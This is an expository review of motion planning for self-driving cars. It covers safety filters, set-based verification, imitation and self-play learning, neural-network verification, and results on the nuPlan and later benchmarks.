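$$u\le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v}-1\right)$$

At 10 m/s, with *b* = 5 m/s² and *α* = 2 per second, the car may accelerate at up to 1 m/s² when it is 16 m away. At 13 m it must brake at 2 m/s² or harder, and at 10 m it must brake at the full 5 m/s². The filter brakes gently at first, while the Munich method does not override the planner until its last verified escape begins.

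This guarantee also holds with any planner, but only if the filter always has a permitted command to choose. If a wet road limits the car in the example to 4 m/s², no command satisfies the condition once *h* reaches zero. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) addresses such conflicts between safety and the limits of brakes or steering. It provides tests for linear systems that show in advance where the filter will have a solution.

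A filter can also keep a system safe while stopping it from reaching its goal. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies controllers that would reach their target on their own but, once filtered, may settle somewhere else or loop. For example, a car might stay behind an obstacle it could have driven around.

### What the proof takes for granted

Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view. The software adds imaginary vehicles at the edge of the sensors' range to allow for traffic further away. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) extends the prediction to road users who may be hidden. Neither measure helps if the perception software misses a person in plain view, because the prediction then has no region for that person. The movement limits also depend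 on the type of road user, which Uber's software repeatedly got wrong for Elaine Herzberg.

The limits may be too tight. Koschi and colleagues checked theirs against recordings of 11 pedestrians, and every recorded position fell inside the predicted region, but all 11 were walking. At the limit of 0.6 m/s², someone standing still needs more than three seconds to reach 2 m/s. A child who reaches that speed in one second covers a metre in that time, while the prediction allows for 30 cm. The software raises the limit when it measures faster movement, but that may be too late for an escape that relied on the old limit.

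The proof also depends on other people obeying the law as encoded in the software. If the pedestrian in the example approached the road away from any crossing at 1 m/s, they could stop within 0.83 m. Given exact measurements, the software would then assume that they stop before the car's path, and the car could drive on. Koschi and colleagues' software drops this assumption once the pedestrian can no longer stop in time, but by then the car may be unable to stop either.

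Pek's group avoided this problem in the jaywalker scene by first switching off the rule against crossing. Pek suggests a separate prediction module could decide when to switch it off. The proof would then depend on that module whenever someone is about to step into the road illegally.

Springer Nature's press release, *Self-driving cars drive more safely with new algorithm*, includes the condition that other road users drive legally. Pek and Althoff say that if a collision still happens, the developer can show that someone else broke the rules. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety offers much the same defence.

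The car must also be able to drive the escape as planned. In one of the track tests with a pedestrian, the BMW was up to 2.25 m ahead of or behind its planned position. Pek and Althoff suggest enlarging the obstacles by a safety margin to cover such errors, but that only works if the margin is large enough. Errors on an icy road could exceed a margin chosen on a dry track.

The induction also needs a safe starting state. A parked car is already in one, but a car travelling at 100 km/h when its driver switches the system on may not be, so the software has to find a first escape before it takes over. It has to find a new escape if another driver breaks a rule and makes the stored one useless.

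### The price of worst-case assumptions

A car that allows for every possible action by other road users can brake for actions that almost never happen. To measure this, Pek's group had a person drive a 17 km route between two BMW sites four times in afternoon traffic in March 2019. The researchers later ran the check on the recordings, using the driver's current steering and acceleration as the proposal.

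On the drive with the most rejections, the software verified 6,056 of 6,157 proposals, or 98.36%. Pek examined the other 101 by hand:

| Reason for rejection | Number | Pek's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Justified |
| Very uncertain measurements | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly in the lane | 3 | Justified |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the software | 33 | False alarm |
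| Solver failed to find an escape | 14 | False alarm |
| Another vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | False alarm |

The 1.64% rejection rate amounts to one rejection about every 13 seconds on average, because the software made almost five checks a second. Many of the rejections came in clusters. The longest false alarm occurred after another vehicle turned into a car park that was not on the map. The software then assumed that vehicle could drive anywhere, and the car would have slowed from 13.6 to 8.9 m/s in response.

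In the group's driving simulator study, the 31 participants felt significantly safer with the check than with ordinary cruise control in four of five motorway scenarios, and rated it significantly more comfortable in three. However, the version with the check also had information about cars cutting in that the ordinary cruise control lacked, so the study cannot separate the benefit of verification from that of better information.

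Predicted regions grow quickly with time, so a gentler escape, which takes longer, has to avoid larger regions. A car travelling at 10 m/s stops in 2.5 seconds if it brakes at 4 m/s², but needs five seconds at 2 m/s². Under Koschi and colleagues' limits, a pedestrian who is initially standing still could cover 1.9 m in 2.5 seconds and 6.7 m in five. The software will therefore reject more proposals if every escape has to be comfortable. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses braking of 4 m/s² as a compromise.

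Another way to reduce false alarms is to describe lawful behaviour in more detail. A third of the rejections on the BMW route came from missing right-of-way rules. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) shows how to remove illegal movements from the predicted region more precisely while keeping all the legal ones, which leaves the car more room. But each added rule is another that other road users must obey for the proof to hold.

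When a proposal is rejected, a system can try other fallbacks before an emergency manoeuvre. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), each driving behaviour supplies both a planned trajectory and its own fail-safe trajectory, and the system has further fallback layers. Production cars with two planners switch between them in a related way.

Runtime enforcement works on individual commands. Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, place an enforcer between the controller and the car that can block, delay or insert commands. It uses reachability analysis to choose the corrections and can act between the controller's regular time steps. In their example, a car travelling at 10 m/s is 95 m behind another and must stay more than 10 m away, but its faulty controller keeps telling it to accelerate:

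| Time | Controller's command | Enforcer's action |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | Accelerate | Delays it to 1.29 s |
| 5.22 s | None | Inserts a command to hold speed |
| 9.0 s | Accelerate | Blocks it |
| 10.67 s | None | Inserts a command to slow down |

These corrections disturb the drive less than a full escape manoeuvre would, but the enforcer can still be very cautious. It blocks acceleration at a gap of 79 m to keep the gap at 10 m or more. The example also assumes that the car in front holds a constant 50 km/h, whereas the Munich prediction allows for hard braking at any moment.

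## ChauffeurNet and GigaFlow: learning to drive by imitation and by trial

The Munich proof covers learned planners because it doesn't depend on how a planner works. A developer who wants to trust the planner itself needs a different safety argument, usually that the planner has trained on an enormous variety of driving and does well in tests. Two research projects show how much this argument can support. ChauffeurNet learned by imitating people, and GigaFlow's planner learned by trial and error in simulation.

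### Imitating human drivers

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a neural network trained for Waymo on about 26 million examples of human driving, equal to about 60 days of continuous driving.

ChauffeurNet is a learned planner inside a conventional system, not an end-to-end system. Perception software draws the scene from above as a set of pictures, each covering 80 m by 80 m, and the network receives these instead of camera images. They show the lanes, the traffic lights, the speed limits, the intended route, the car itself, the other road users over the past second and the car's own path over the past eight seconds. The network produces ten points 0.2 seconds apart, each with a heading and a speed. A controller turns this two-second trajectory into steering and braking.

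Bansal and colleagues found that plain imitation, also called behaviour cloning, was not enough, even with so much data and with perception already handled. On a narrow street with a parked car, for instance, the network would get stuck behind the car or hit it, although there was room to pass.

### Compounding error

Good drivers stay near the middle of their lane, so recordings of them contain few examples of what to do anywhere else. If a model trained to imitate them drifts half a metre to one side, it is in a less familiar situation and more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further away. This is distribution shift, where a model encounters situations that differ from those in its training data, and in this case the model's own mistakes cause the shift.

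Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage:

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

*J* is the expected total cost of a drive of *T* steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. *π*\* is the expert, *π̂* is the imitator, and *ε* is the probability that the imitator chooses wrongly in a situation the expert would have been in. If every mistake costs 1, the last term is an upper limit on how many more mistakes the imitator is expected to make than the expert.

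Suppose the imitator makes ten decisions a second for one minute, with an error rate of 0.0001 per step. If its mistakes didn't affect its later inputs, it would make 600 × 0.0001 = 0.06 of them on average. When they do, the upper bound on that average is 600² × 0.0001 = 36. The number of steps is squared because the first mistake can happen at any step, and in the worst case every later step goes wrong too.

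The figure of 36 is an upper bound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an artificial problem in which the number of mistakes does grow with the square of the length, and its formula gives about 17 for these numbers. Mistakes in driving often matter less, because a car that has drifted can steer back. If each mistake adds a cost of at most *u*, and *ε* is the error rate in the situations that the imitator itself gets into, the bound falls to *uTε*, which is 0.3 when *u* = 5.

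*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, by Foster, Block and Misra, re-examines the belief that plain imitation must scale badly with task length. In their experiments, which included Atari games, the gap between the imitator's performance and the expert's did not grow on longer tasks.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The imitator drives, an expert labels the situations it reached with the correct action, and the imitator retrains on all the data collected so far. This is awkward for cars because the most useful situations to label are often dangerous.

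### Causal confusion

An imitator can also match the recordings for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light, visible in the training images, that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can predict braking very well from the light alone. But when the network drives, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so the light cannot prompt it to start braking for a pedestrian.

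ChauffeurNet had the same problem with the car's past motion. A driver approaching a stop sign is already slowing down, so the network could learn to predict a stop from the slowing and ignore the sign, in which case it would never begin to slow on its own. Bansal and colleagues hid the past path in half of the training examples, which forced the network to use other cues. They later ran the final version through 20 simulated scenarios with and without the stop sign, and it behaved correctly in all of them.

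Causal confusion is a particular problem for the safety argument because the usual measurements can miss it. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a video-game city that compared two networks, identical except that one also received the car's past path. That network predicted human driving better on recordings it had not trained on. But when the two networks drove, it went about half as far as the other and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, although the counts varied widely.

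Researchers disagree about what to call this. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) argues that it is only a more visible case of the shift that an imitator's own actions produce. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats it as a widespread kind of causal confusion, in which the imitator repeats its previous action. *GABRIL* (2025) still calls causal confusion common, and uses records of where people look to guide the network towards what matters.

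### What the invented mistakes changed

Bansal and colleagues wanted the benefit of DAgger without putting anyone in danger, so they created artificial driving mistakes by altering recorded trajectories. They shifted a trajectory's midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, changed the car's heading there by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path from the original start through the new midpoint to the original end. The network could then learn to recover from mistakes. Some of the altered trajectories hit other cars or left the road, which never happened in the recordings. Each altered example counted a tenth as much as a real one, so that the network would not learn to swerve.

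They also changed the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. An imitation loss measures only the difference from the human driver, and treats a harmless deviation much like one that ends in a crash. The new collision loss measures overlap with other road users:

$$L_{\text{collision}}=\frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y}B_k(x,y)\,O_k(x,y)$$

For each pixel of an image *W* pixels wide and *H* high, *B<sub>k</sub>* is the network's estimate of the probability that its own car covers that pixel at step *k*. *O<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if another road user covers the pixel at that step and 0 otherwise. Other losses penalise leaving the road and straying from the intended path. In the final version, training ignored the imitation losses for a random half of the examples and used only the new losses.

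The group tested five versions in simulation, with 20 runs of each situation:

| Version | Passing a parked car | Recovering from a push off course before a bend |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Hits it about half the time, sometimes gets stuck | Never recovers |
| With altered trajectories | Hits it about half the time | Recovers in the slower half of the runs |
| With the new losses as well | Hits it about half the time | Recovers in the slower half of the runs |
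| Same, with imitation at half weight | Hits it about half the time | Always recovers |
| Same, ignoring imitation in half the examples | Hits it in 10% of runs | Always recovers |

In some of the parked-car runs, the car started too fast to have time to steer round the parked car, so the remaining 10% doesn't reflect only the planner's skill. Behind a much slower car, the final version sometimes tried to pass and grazed the left edge of the road, and the version with imitation at half weight did better.

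All five versions handled stop signs, red lights and ordinary lane-following well, so a test of routine driving would not have distinguished them. An open-loop test, which compares a planner's output with a recording, ranked them in the wrong order. Over 10,000 recorded examples, the imitation-only version stayed closer to the human driver than the final version did. The difference in driving appeared only in closed-loop tests, where the planner's actions change what happens next. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, likewise find that distance from a recorded trajectory is limited evidence of safe driving.

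The final version also drove a real car and handled turns and stop signs, but Bansal and colleagues considered it "not yet fully competitive with motion planning approaches". It could not do U-turns, and because its input covered only 64 m ahead and 40 m to each side, it had trouble merging at T-junctions and turning from fast roads. They expected learning to merge would require exploration in simulation.

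### GigaFlow: learning from simulated traffic

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used no human driving data in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. GigaFlow, the simulator they built at Apple, runs 38,400 copies of a simple road world, each with up to 150 road users. A single neural network controls all the road users, so the traffic improves as the network does. Mobileye also uses this method, called self-play, and computers mastered Go with it.

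Every road user has places to reach and receives a reward for what it does. The main terms are:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the final goal | 1 |
| Collision at speed *v* (m/s) | −(*α* + 0.1*v*), with *α* between 0 and 3 |
| Leaving the road | −*α*, with *α* between 0 and 3 |
| Crossing the line at a red light | −*α*, with *α* between 0 and 1 |
| Exceeding a comfort limit on acceleration or jerk | −*α*, with *α* between 0 and 0.1 |

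Smaller terms encourage driving forwards in the middle of the lane. The simulator draws each weight *α* at random for every road user. A road user with a low collision weight drives recklessly, because it loses less from a slow crash than it gains from reaching a goal. The network receives the weights of the road user it is controlling but not those of the others, so it has to cope with drivers whose intentions it can't see. The simulator also makes up to 5% of road users occasionally blind to other vehicles, and makes up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

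At each step the network picks one of 12 combinations of forward and sideways jerk. A second network estimates how much reward will follow, and training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than that estimate. The software discards about 80% of the steps because most driving is uneventful and the network learns little from it.

A full GigaFlow training run covers 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. It costs less than $5 per million km, or under $8,000 in total. When several motorway lanes narrowed to one, cars in the far lane still merged unreliably after about 3 million km of training, but all of them managed it after 90 million.

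### Results on outside benchmarks

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the same network, without further training, on three benchmarks built by other groups. CARLA is a simulated city, while Waymax and nuPlan start from scenes recorded on real roads.

| Benchmark | Best earlier planner | GigaFlow |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three tests | 88.3 | 94.7 |
| Waymax | 94.3 | 99.2 |
| nuPlan | 92.2 | 93.8 |

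The results on recorded scenes are stronger evidence of generalisation than the CARLA results, because GigaFlow trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps. On Waymax, the planner had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The group reviewed every collision and judged that the planner could have avoided five. It attributed the rest to simulated cars that swerved into the planner's car or to scenes that began with a collision. However, each scene lasts only eight seconds, and the combined Waymax score is the group's own metric.

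In a longer test inside GigaFlow, the planner averaged 3 million km between incidents, counting every collision and departure from the road. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. But for this test the group set every simulated driver to a safe style, removed the random disturbances from the cars' movement and made each car allow an extra 10 cm on every side. The result shows that careful copies of the planner rarely hit each other, but leaves open how it would do among people who are tired, drunk or in a hurry.

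Simulation solves the problem of driving enough miles. At its training speed, GigaFlow could cover Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in about two and a half days, while a hundred real cars would need 12.5 years. Those miles count as evidence only if the reward describes good driving and the simulated world resembles the real one.

### When the reward is wrong

A planner trained by reinforcement learning may score well in ways its designers did not intend. Even GigaFlow's simple penalty for red lights needed care. Training multiplies the value of a future reward by 0.999 for every 0.3 seconds of delay, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.97 after a ten-second wait and 0.67 after two minutes. If that is the only reward ahead, a driver with a red-light penalty of 0.2 scores higher by waiting at the ten-second light but running the two-minute one.

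Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore limited red lights in training to ten seconds. They report that the planner still waits at much longer red lights in the benchmarks, because it reacts only to the current scene. Someone who read only the reward function would not know that safe behaviour at red lights depended on this change to the simulated traffic lights.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, had less success reproducing GigaFlow for the Estonian city of Tartu. Their simulator drew each red light as a line across the lane entering the junction. Some cars learned to avoid the penalty by driving round the end of the line in the oncoming lane and then rejoining their own. This explained about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they examined. Most of the others arose because CARLA, unlike their simulator, also penalises a car that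 has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light changes.

Their planners scored between 17 and 30 on the CARLA tests, against 92 to 99 for GigaFlow. The results aren't directly comparable, because they used networks about a tenth of the size and at most 630 years of simulated driving. But as far as they could tell, they modelled red lights in much the same way as GigaFlow, and they could not explain why GigaFlow's planner hardly ever ran them.

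### When the simulator or the traffic is wrong

In early versions of the Tartu simulator, cars took sharp bends too fast for real tyres to grip. Sisask and colleagues added a limit on grip and made each car respond slightly differently to steering and acceleration, without giving the network the size of the difference. Before these changes, their planners made no real progress in CARLA, where cars handle differently. Because a planner can fail when moved between simulators, developers should expect problems when moving one to a real road.

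GigaFlow's developers had the opposite problem, because their simulator recorded failures that were not real. Once the planner drove well, software bugs caused many of the remaining incidents, including cars "leaving the road" through gaps in the map less than a millimetre wide. The developers found these bugs by watching recordings of the incidents. A bug that hides a crash would be harder to find, because there would be no incident to watch.

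GigaFlow still simplifies driving by giving the planner the positions of nearby road users instead of camera images, and by not explicitly modelling objects that hide others from view. *SHRED* (2026) points out that GigaFlow's pedestrians and cyclists move according to the same model as its cars, and trains each type with its own model. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked only in simulation and say that claims about real driving must wait until someone transfers such a planner to a vehicle.

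Self-play can also cause distribution shift, because a planner trained only among copies of itself may misjudge people. According to *SPACeR* (2025), planners that only maximise a reward can behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with humans. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested planners at stages up to 100 billion steps of self-play, both in traffic like their own and among cars that followed a standard formula for keeping their distance. More training alone did not close the performance gap between the two settings. The paper recommends randomising the reward weights, as GigaFlow does, to produce more varied traffic. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, instead add a small amount of human driving data. Guan and colleagues also consider reinforcement learning more useful as a complement to imitation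 than as a replacement.

### What a verifier can prove about a network

Testing can only sample situations, so researchers have also tried to prove properties of the trained network itself. Neural-network verification takes a network *N*, a set *X* of inputs and a set *Y* of acceptable outputs, and tries to prove that

$$N(x)\in Y\quad\text{for every } x\in X$$

For example, *X* might contain every scene with a stationary car between 5 and 10 m ahead, and *Y* every command that brakes.

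Many networks consist of units with two states, one that passes on a positive number unchanged and one that replaces a negative number with zero. Fixing the state of every unit reduces the network to a linear formula that is easy to check. If *n* units could be in either state, there are up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> such formulas. Researchers have used this approach to prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 units. GigaFlow's planner has three main layers of 1,024 units each. If all those units were of this kind and could be in either state, there would be more than 10<sup>924</sup> cases. Verifiers can rule out many cases at once, but in general the work still grows far too fast as units are added.

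A quicker method calculates upper and lower limits for each unit and passes them through the network. It never approves an unsafe network, but it may fail to approve a safe one. Suppose two units always produce the same number, between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The answer is always 0, but limits that treat the units separately allow anything from −1 to 1. Over many layers, the limits can become too wide to be useful. Such methods let verifiers handle much larger image-recognition networks, but typically only to prove that very slight changes to the pixels of one particular image don't change the answer.

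It is also hard to specify what to prove about a full driving model. Nobody has a formula for the set of all camera images that contain a pedestrian, and a proof about small changes to one image does not cover a different pedestrian in different light. Even a proof that every decision is acceptable would not show that a drive is free of collisions. To show that, the verifier would have to follow every possible state through the network, the car's movement and the reactions of other road users, and its bounds would loosen at each step. Hu and colleagues call formal verification of such opaque planners "extremely challenging".

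Checking each proposed trajectory, as the Munich method does, avoids having to verify the network. PlusAI (2026), which develops automated trucks, trains its planner with self-play. The planner proposes several trajectories, and a separate safety layer checks them for collisions and violations of other basic constraints before the truck follows one.

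## The nuPlan benchmark: the three families on the same test

Boss, Bertha and ChauffeurNet drove on different roads, and each team chose its own tests, so their results cannot show which kind of planner drives best. The nuPlan benchmark, from the self-driving company Motional, tests every planner on the same scenes. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues built it from 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore (*Towards learning-based planning*, 2024). Software labelled the other road users, inferred the state of the traffic lights from how traffic moved, and identified 73 types of scenario. The recordings exclude night and heavy rain, which would have made the labels less accurate.

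Each test lasts 15 seconds and starts from a recorded moment. The planner receives a detailed map and the position, size and speed of the objects nearby. nuPlan scores it in three ways:

- **Open-loop:** The recording plays unchanged, and the score measures how closely the planned path matches what the human driver did over the next eight seconds.
- **Closed-loop, non-reactive:** The planner drives the car, while everyone else repeats their recorded movements.
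- **Closed-loop, reactive:** The planner drives, and other vehicles adjust their speed to the traffic ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists still repeat their recorded movements.

Both closed-loop scores use the same formula:

$$\text{score}=\prod_i m_i\times\frac{5\,s_{\text{time to collision}}+5\,s_{\text{progress}}+4\,s_{\text{speed limit}}+2\,s_{\text{comfort}}}{16}$$

The multipliers *m<sub>i</sub>* cover at-fault collisions, leaving the road, driving against the traffic and failing to make progress. A serious failure usually sets one of them to zero, which makes the score for that scenario zero. A car that breaks no limit but covers only 60% of the human driver's distance gets (5 + 3 + 4 + 2)/16, or 87.5 out of 100.

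### The Intelligent Driver Model

The reactive vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which three physicists published in 2000 to describe congested traffic. It is also one of the planners that nuPlan tests. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, give its equation:

$$\text{acceleration}=a-a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta}-a\,(s^*/s)^2$$

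The car's speed is *v*, its target speed is *v*<sub>0</sub>, and the gap to the vehicle ahead is *s*. Engineers choose the maximum acceleration *a*, the safety margin *s*\* and the exponent *δ*, which sets how sharply acceleration falls off near the target speed. With *a* = 1 m/s², *v*<sub>0</sub> = 15 m/s, *s*\* = 15 m and *δ* = 4, a car travelling at 10 m/s accelerates at 0.55 m/s² if the gap is 30 m and brakes at 1.45 m/s² if it is 10 m.

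The equation sets only the speed. A search through the map chooses which lanes to follow, and the car stays on their centre line. The car stops behind a parked delivery van and waits until the van leaves.

### The planner that won in 2023

Dauner and colleagues entered the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams and won. Their planner, PDM-Closed, runs the Intelligent Driver Model many times over and picks the best result:

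1. Search the map for a sequence of lanes that follows the route, and take their centre line.
2. Predict that every other road user will keep its current speed and direction for eight seconds.
3. Generate 15 candidate trajectories with the Intelligent Driver Model, using five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, and three sideways positions: on the centre line and one metre to either side.
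4. Simulate four seconds of each candidate with the same controller and vehicle model that nuPlan uses, to find out where the car would really go.
5. Score each simulated drive on traffic rules, progress and comfort.
6. Follow the candidate with the highest score. If even that one would lead to a collision within two seconds, brake hard instead.

Removing the sideways positions lowered the reactive score from 92 to 89, removing the choice of speeds lowered it to 88, and removing the predictions lowered it to 86. Dauner and colleagues call the planner rule-based, but steps 3 to 6 are also a small optimisation over 15 candidates, whereas Bertha's solver searched a continuous range. Boss chose its trajectories in much the same way as this planner.

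PDM-Closed did badly in the open-loop test, which counted for a third of the challenge score, so the team added a neural network that shifts the planned points and named the result PDM-Hybrid. The network changes only points more than two seconds ahead. Since nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of a plan, the network doesn't affect how the car drives.

| Planner | Type | Reactive | Non-reactive | Open-loop |
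|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 53 | 82 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 59 | 83 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 50 | 86 |
| IDM | Rule-based | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based, with scoring | 92 | 93 | 42 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Hybrid | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Replay of the human driver | – | 80 | 94 | 100 |

These scores come from Val14, a set of 1,118 scenarios that Dauner and colleagues assembled and that later researchers adopted. A model more than twenty years old beat every learned planner in closed loop. The average of the three scores is 76 for PDM-Closed and 90 for PDM-Hybrid, and the runner-up in the challenge had 87. The network therefore won the competition without changing how the car drove. (The version that the team entered used a different network, with the same scores.)

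Karnchanachari and colleagues reported that the runner-up passed a learned prediction through an optimiser, and that the third-placed team added a collision check to a learned planner. They concluded that learned planners needed this kind of correction to drive in closed loop.

### Why open-loop and closed-loop scores disagreed

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of any planner, but it receives only the lane's centre line and the car's own recent movement. It can predict a human driver's path well because people mostly follow their lane at a steady speed, but it would drive into a stopped car because it has no information about other vehicles or pedestrians.

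The open-loop test also penalises good driving that differs from the recording. In one of Dauner and colleagues' examples, IDM scores low in open loop because it takes a different lane from the human driver, but high in closed loop because it stays safely on the road. PDM-Open predicts the right lane, but in closed loop its small errors accumulate until the car leaves the road. Changes that improved one score often lowered the other. Cutting IDM's maximum acceleration to a tenth raised its open-loop score from 38 to 48 and lowered its reactive closed-loop score from 77 to 54. Letting PDM-Hybrid's network correct every point instead of only the distant ones raised the open-loop score from 84 to 87 and lowered the reactive score from 92 to 58.

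Giving a network the car's past movement had a similar effect. In a version of PDM-Open without the centre line, adding past movement raised the open-loop score from 69 to 72 but cut the reactive score from 51 to 38. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in their video-game drivers.

### Unfamiliar cities and unusual scenarios

The 2023 result seemed to contradict the usual view that rules generalise badly and learning generalises well. Learned planners do not always generalise well. When Karnchanachari and colleagues trained Urban Driver only on Las Vegas and tested it in all four cities, its reactive score was 57 in Las Vegas, 50 in Boston, 32 in Pittsburgh and 18 in Singapore, where people drive on the left.

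But Val14 consists mostly of ordinary driving, and PDM-Closed scored 92 on it even though it cannot change lanes. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced a harder test, interPlan, which adds obstacles, people and new destinations to nuPlan scenes. It has 80 scenarios, ten for each of eight types, including roadworks, accident sites, jaywalkers and parked vehicles that a car can pass only by using the oncoming lane.

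PDM-Closed fell from 92 to 42. It scored 74 when it could get round a parked car using one of its sideways positions, 9 when it had to use the oncoming lane, and 0 at accident sites. In the 30 scenarios that required a lane change, it never reached the correct lane, but it still scored 62 because it drove safely and comfortably in the wrong one. With jaywalkers it did worse than plain IDM, partly because it checked for collisions only two seconds ahead. The learned planners still did worse overall. The best scored 25, and Urban Driver fell from 50 to 4.

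Hallgarten and colleagues then used a language model to choose a manoeuvre once a second, such as merging left or overtaking an obstacle, and used PDM-Closed to compute the trajectory. This hybrid scored 53 with a small Llama model. It sometimes switched back and forth between overtaking and waiting for oncoming traffic until it was stuck behind the obstacle. Language models that produced the trajectory directly scored at most 22. All of these language models are now several generations old, so the scores are poor evidence of what a current one could do.

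### Results since 2023

Many newer learned planners use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a trajectory remains. Starting from different noise gives different trajectories, so the planner can consider several manoeuvres. FlowDrive uses a related method called flow matching. The table combines figures from *ExecDiffuser* (Pei, Liang and colleagues, 2026) and *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026). Test14-hard is a set of difficult nuPlan scenarios.

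| Planner | Type | Val14 non-reactive | Val14 reactive | Test14-hard reactive | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based, with scoring | 92.8 | 92.1 | 75.2 | 41.2 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 89.9 | 82.4 | 69.2 | 24.7 |
| FlowDrive | Learned | 91.2 | 85.4 | 73.1 | 37.0 |
| ExecDiffuser | Learned, with a written check | 92.4 | 87.1 | 74.6 | 38.4 |
| GigaFlow | Learned, by self-play | – | 93.8 | – | – |
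| FlowDrive\* | Hybrid | 94.8 | 93.0 | – | 44.1 |
| Mosaic | Hybrid | 95.6 | 94.2 | – | 54.1 |

GigaFlow's planner scores higher than PDM-Closed without any human driving data, so it is no longer true that rules beat learning in closed loop. Planners trained on recordings have nearly caught up with PDM-Closed in non-reactive traffic and are well ahead on its hardest scenarios, where ExecDiffuser scores 79.1 and PDM-Closed 65.1. In reactive traffic on Val14 they are still behind. *G2DP* scored 86.7 there without the car's past movement and 83.9 with it, which again suggests that learned planners rely too heavily on what the car was already doing.

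Mosaic runs PDM-Closed and FlowDrive\* side by side. A shared checker rejects any trajectory that would cause an at-fault collision within two seconds, and a scoring function picks the better remaining trajectory. If neither passes the check, the car makes an emergency stop. Mosaic caused 16 at-fault collisions, compared with 25 for each planner alone. On interPlan, it scored 23% higher than the better of the two planners, without retraining. Le Large and colleagues attribute the drop in collisions to the checker and the better driving to the scoring function.

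Choosing well matters even when one network generates all the candidates. Pei and colleagues improved a diffusion planner's candidates without changing how it chose among them. The best candidate's score rose from 90.3 to 91.4, but the chosen candidate's score fell slightly, from 89.8 to 89.6. ExecDiffuser also trains how the planner chooses. It discards candidates that leave the road or lead to an imminent collision, so it is not purely learned either.

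Scores on interPlan are hard to compare between papers. Pei and colleagues give Diffusion Planner 24.7, while *GRID-Planner* (2026) gives it 52.9 and reports 57.3 for its own diffusion planner. The scores probably differ because some researchers use a larger version of the test. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025), for example, uses 335 scenarios instead of 80. If GRID-Planner and Mosaic were tested on different versions, their scores of 57.3 and 54 don't show which planner is better.

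Newer benchmarks also test end-to-end systems, which nuPlan does not because it gives planners lists of objects rather than sensor data. Guan and colleagues list NAVSIM, which uses recorded sensor data and non-reactive traffic; Bench2Drive, which runs in the CARLA simulator; and WOD-E2E, which covers rare situations and takes human raters' preferences into account.

### Obeying traffic signs

*TrafficSignBench*, published in September 2026 by Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, tests whether planners obey road signs, most of which these scores do not cover. It has an automatic checker for each of 34 signs and places the signs on road layouts from Moscow. In each of its 29,000 scenarios, of which 5,800 are for testing, the sign affects what the planner should do. In the routing scenarios, for instance, the sign forbids the shortest way to the destination. A planner succeeds only if it obeys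 the sign and reaches its destination.

| Planner | Success without sign rules | With written sign rules |
|---|---|---|
| IDM | 7.2% | 76.9% |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 2.9% | 80.0% |
| PlanT-2 (imitation) | 5.9% | 67.3% |

No standard planner succeeded in more than 9.0% of cases. These planners had no explicit access to the sign rules, so their scores reflect missing information as much as poor planning. The written rules in the last column impose constraints, such as braking hard before a stop line, without changing the underlying planner.

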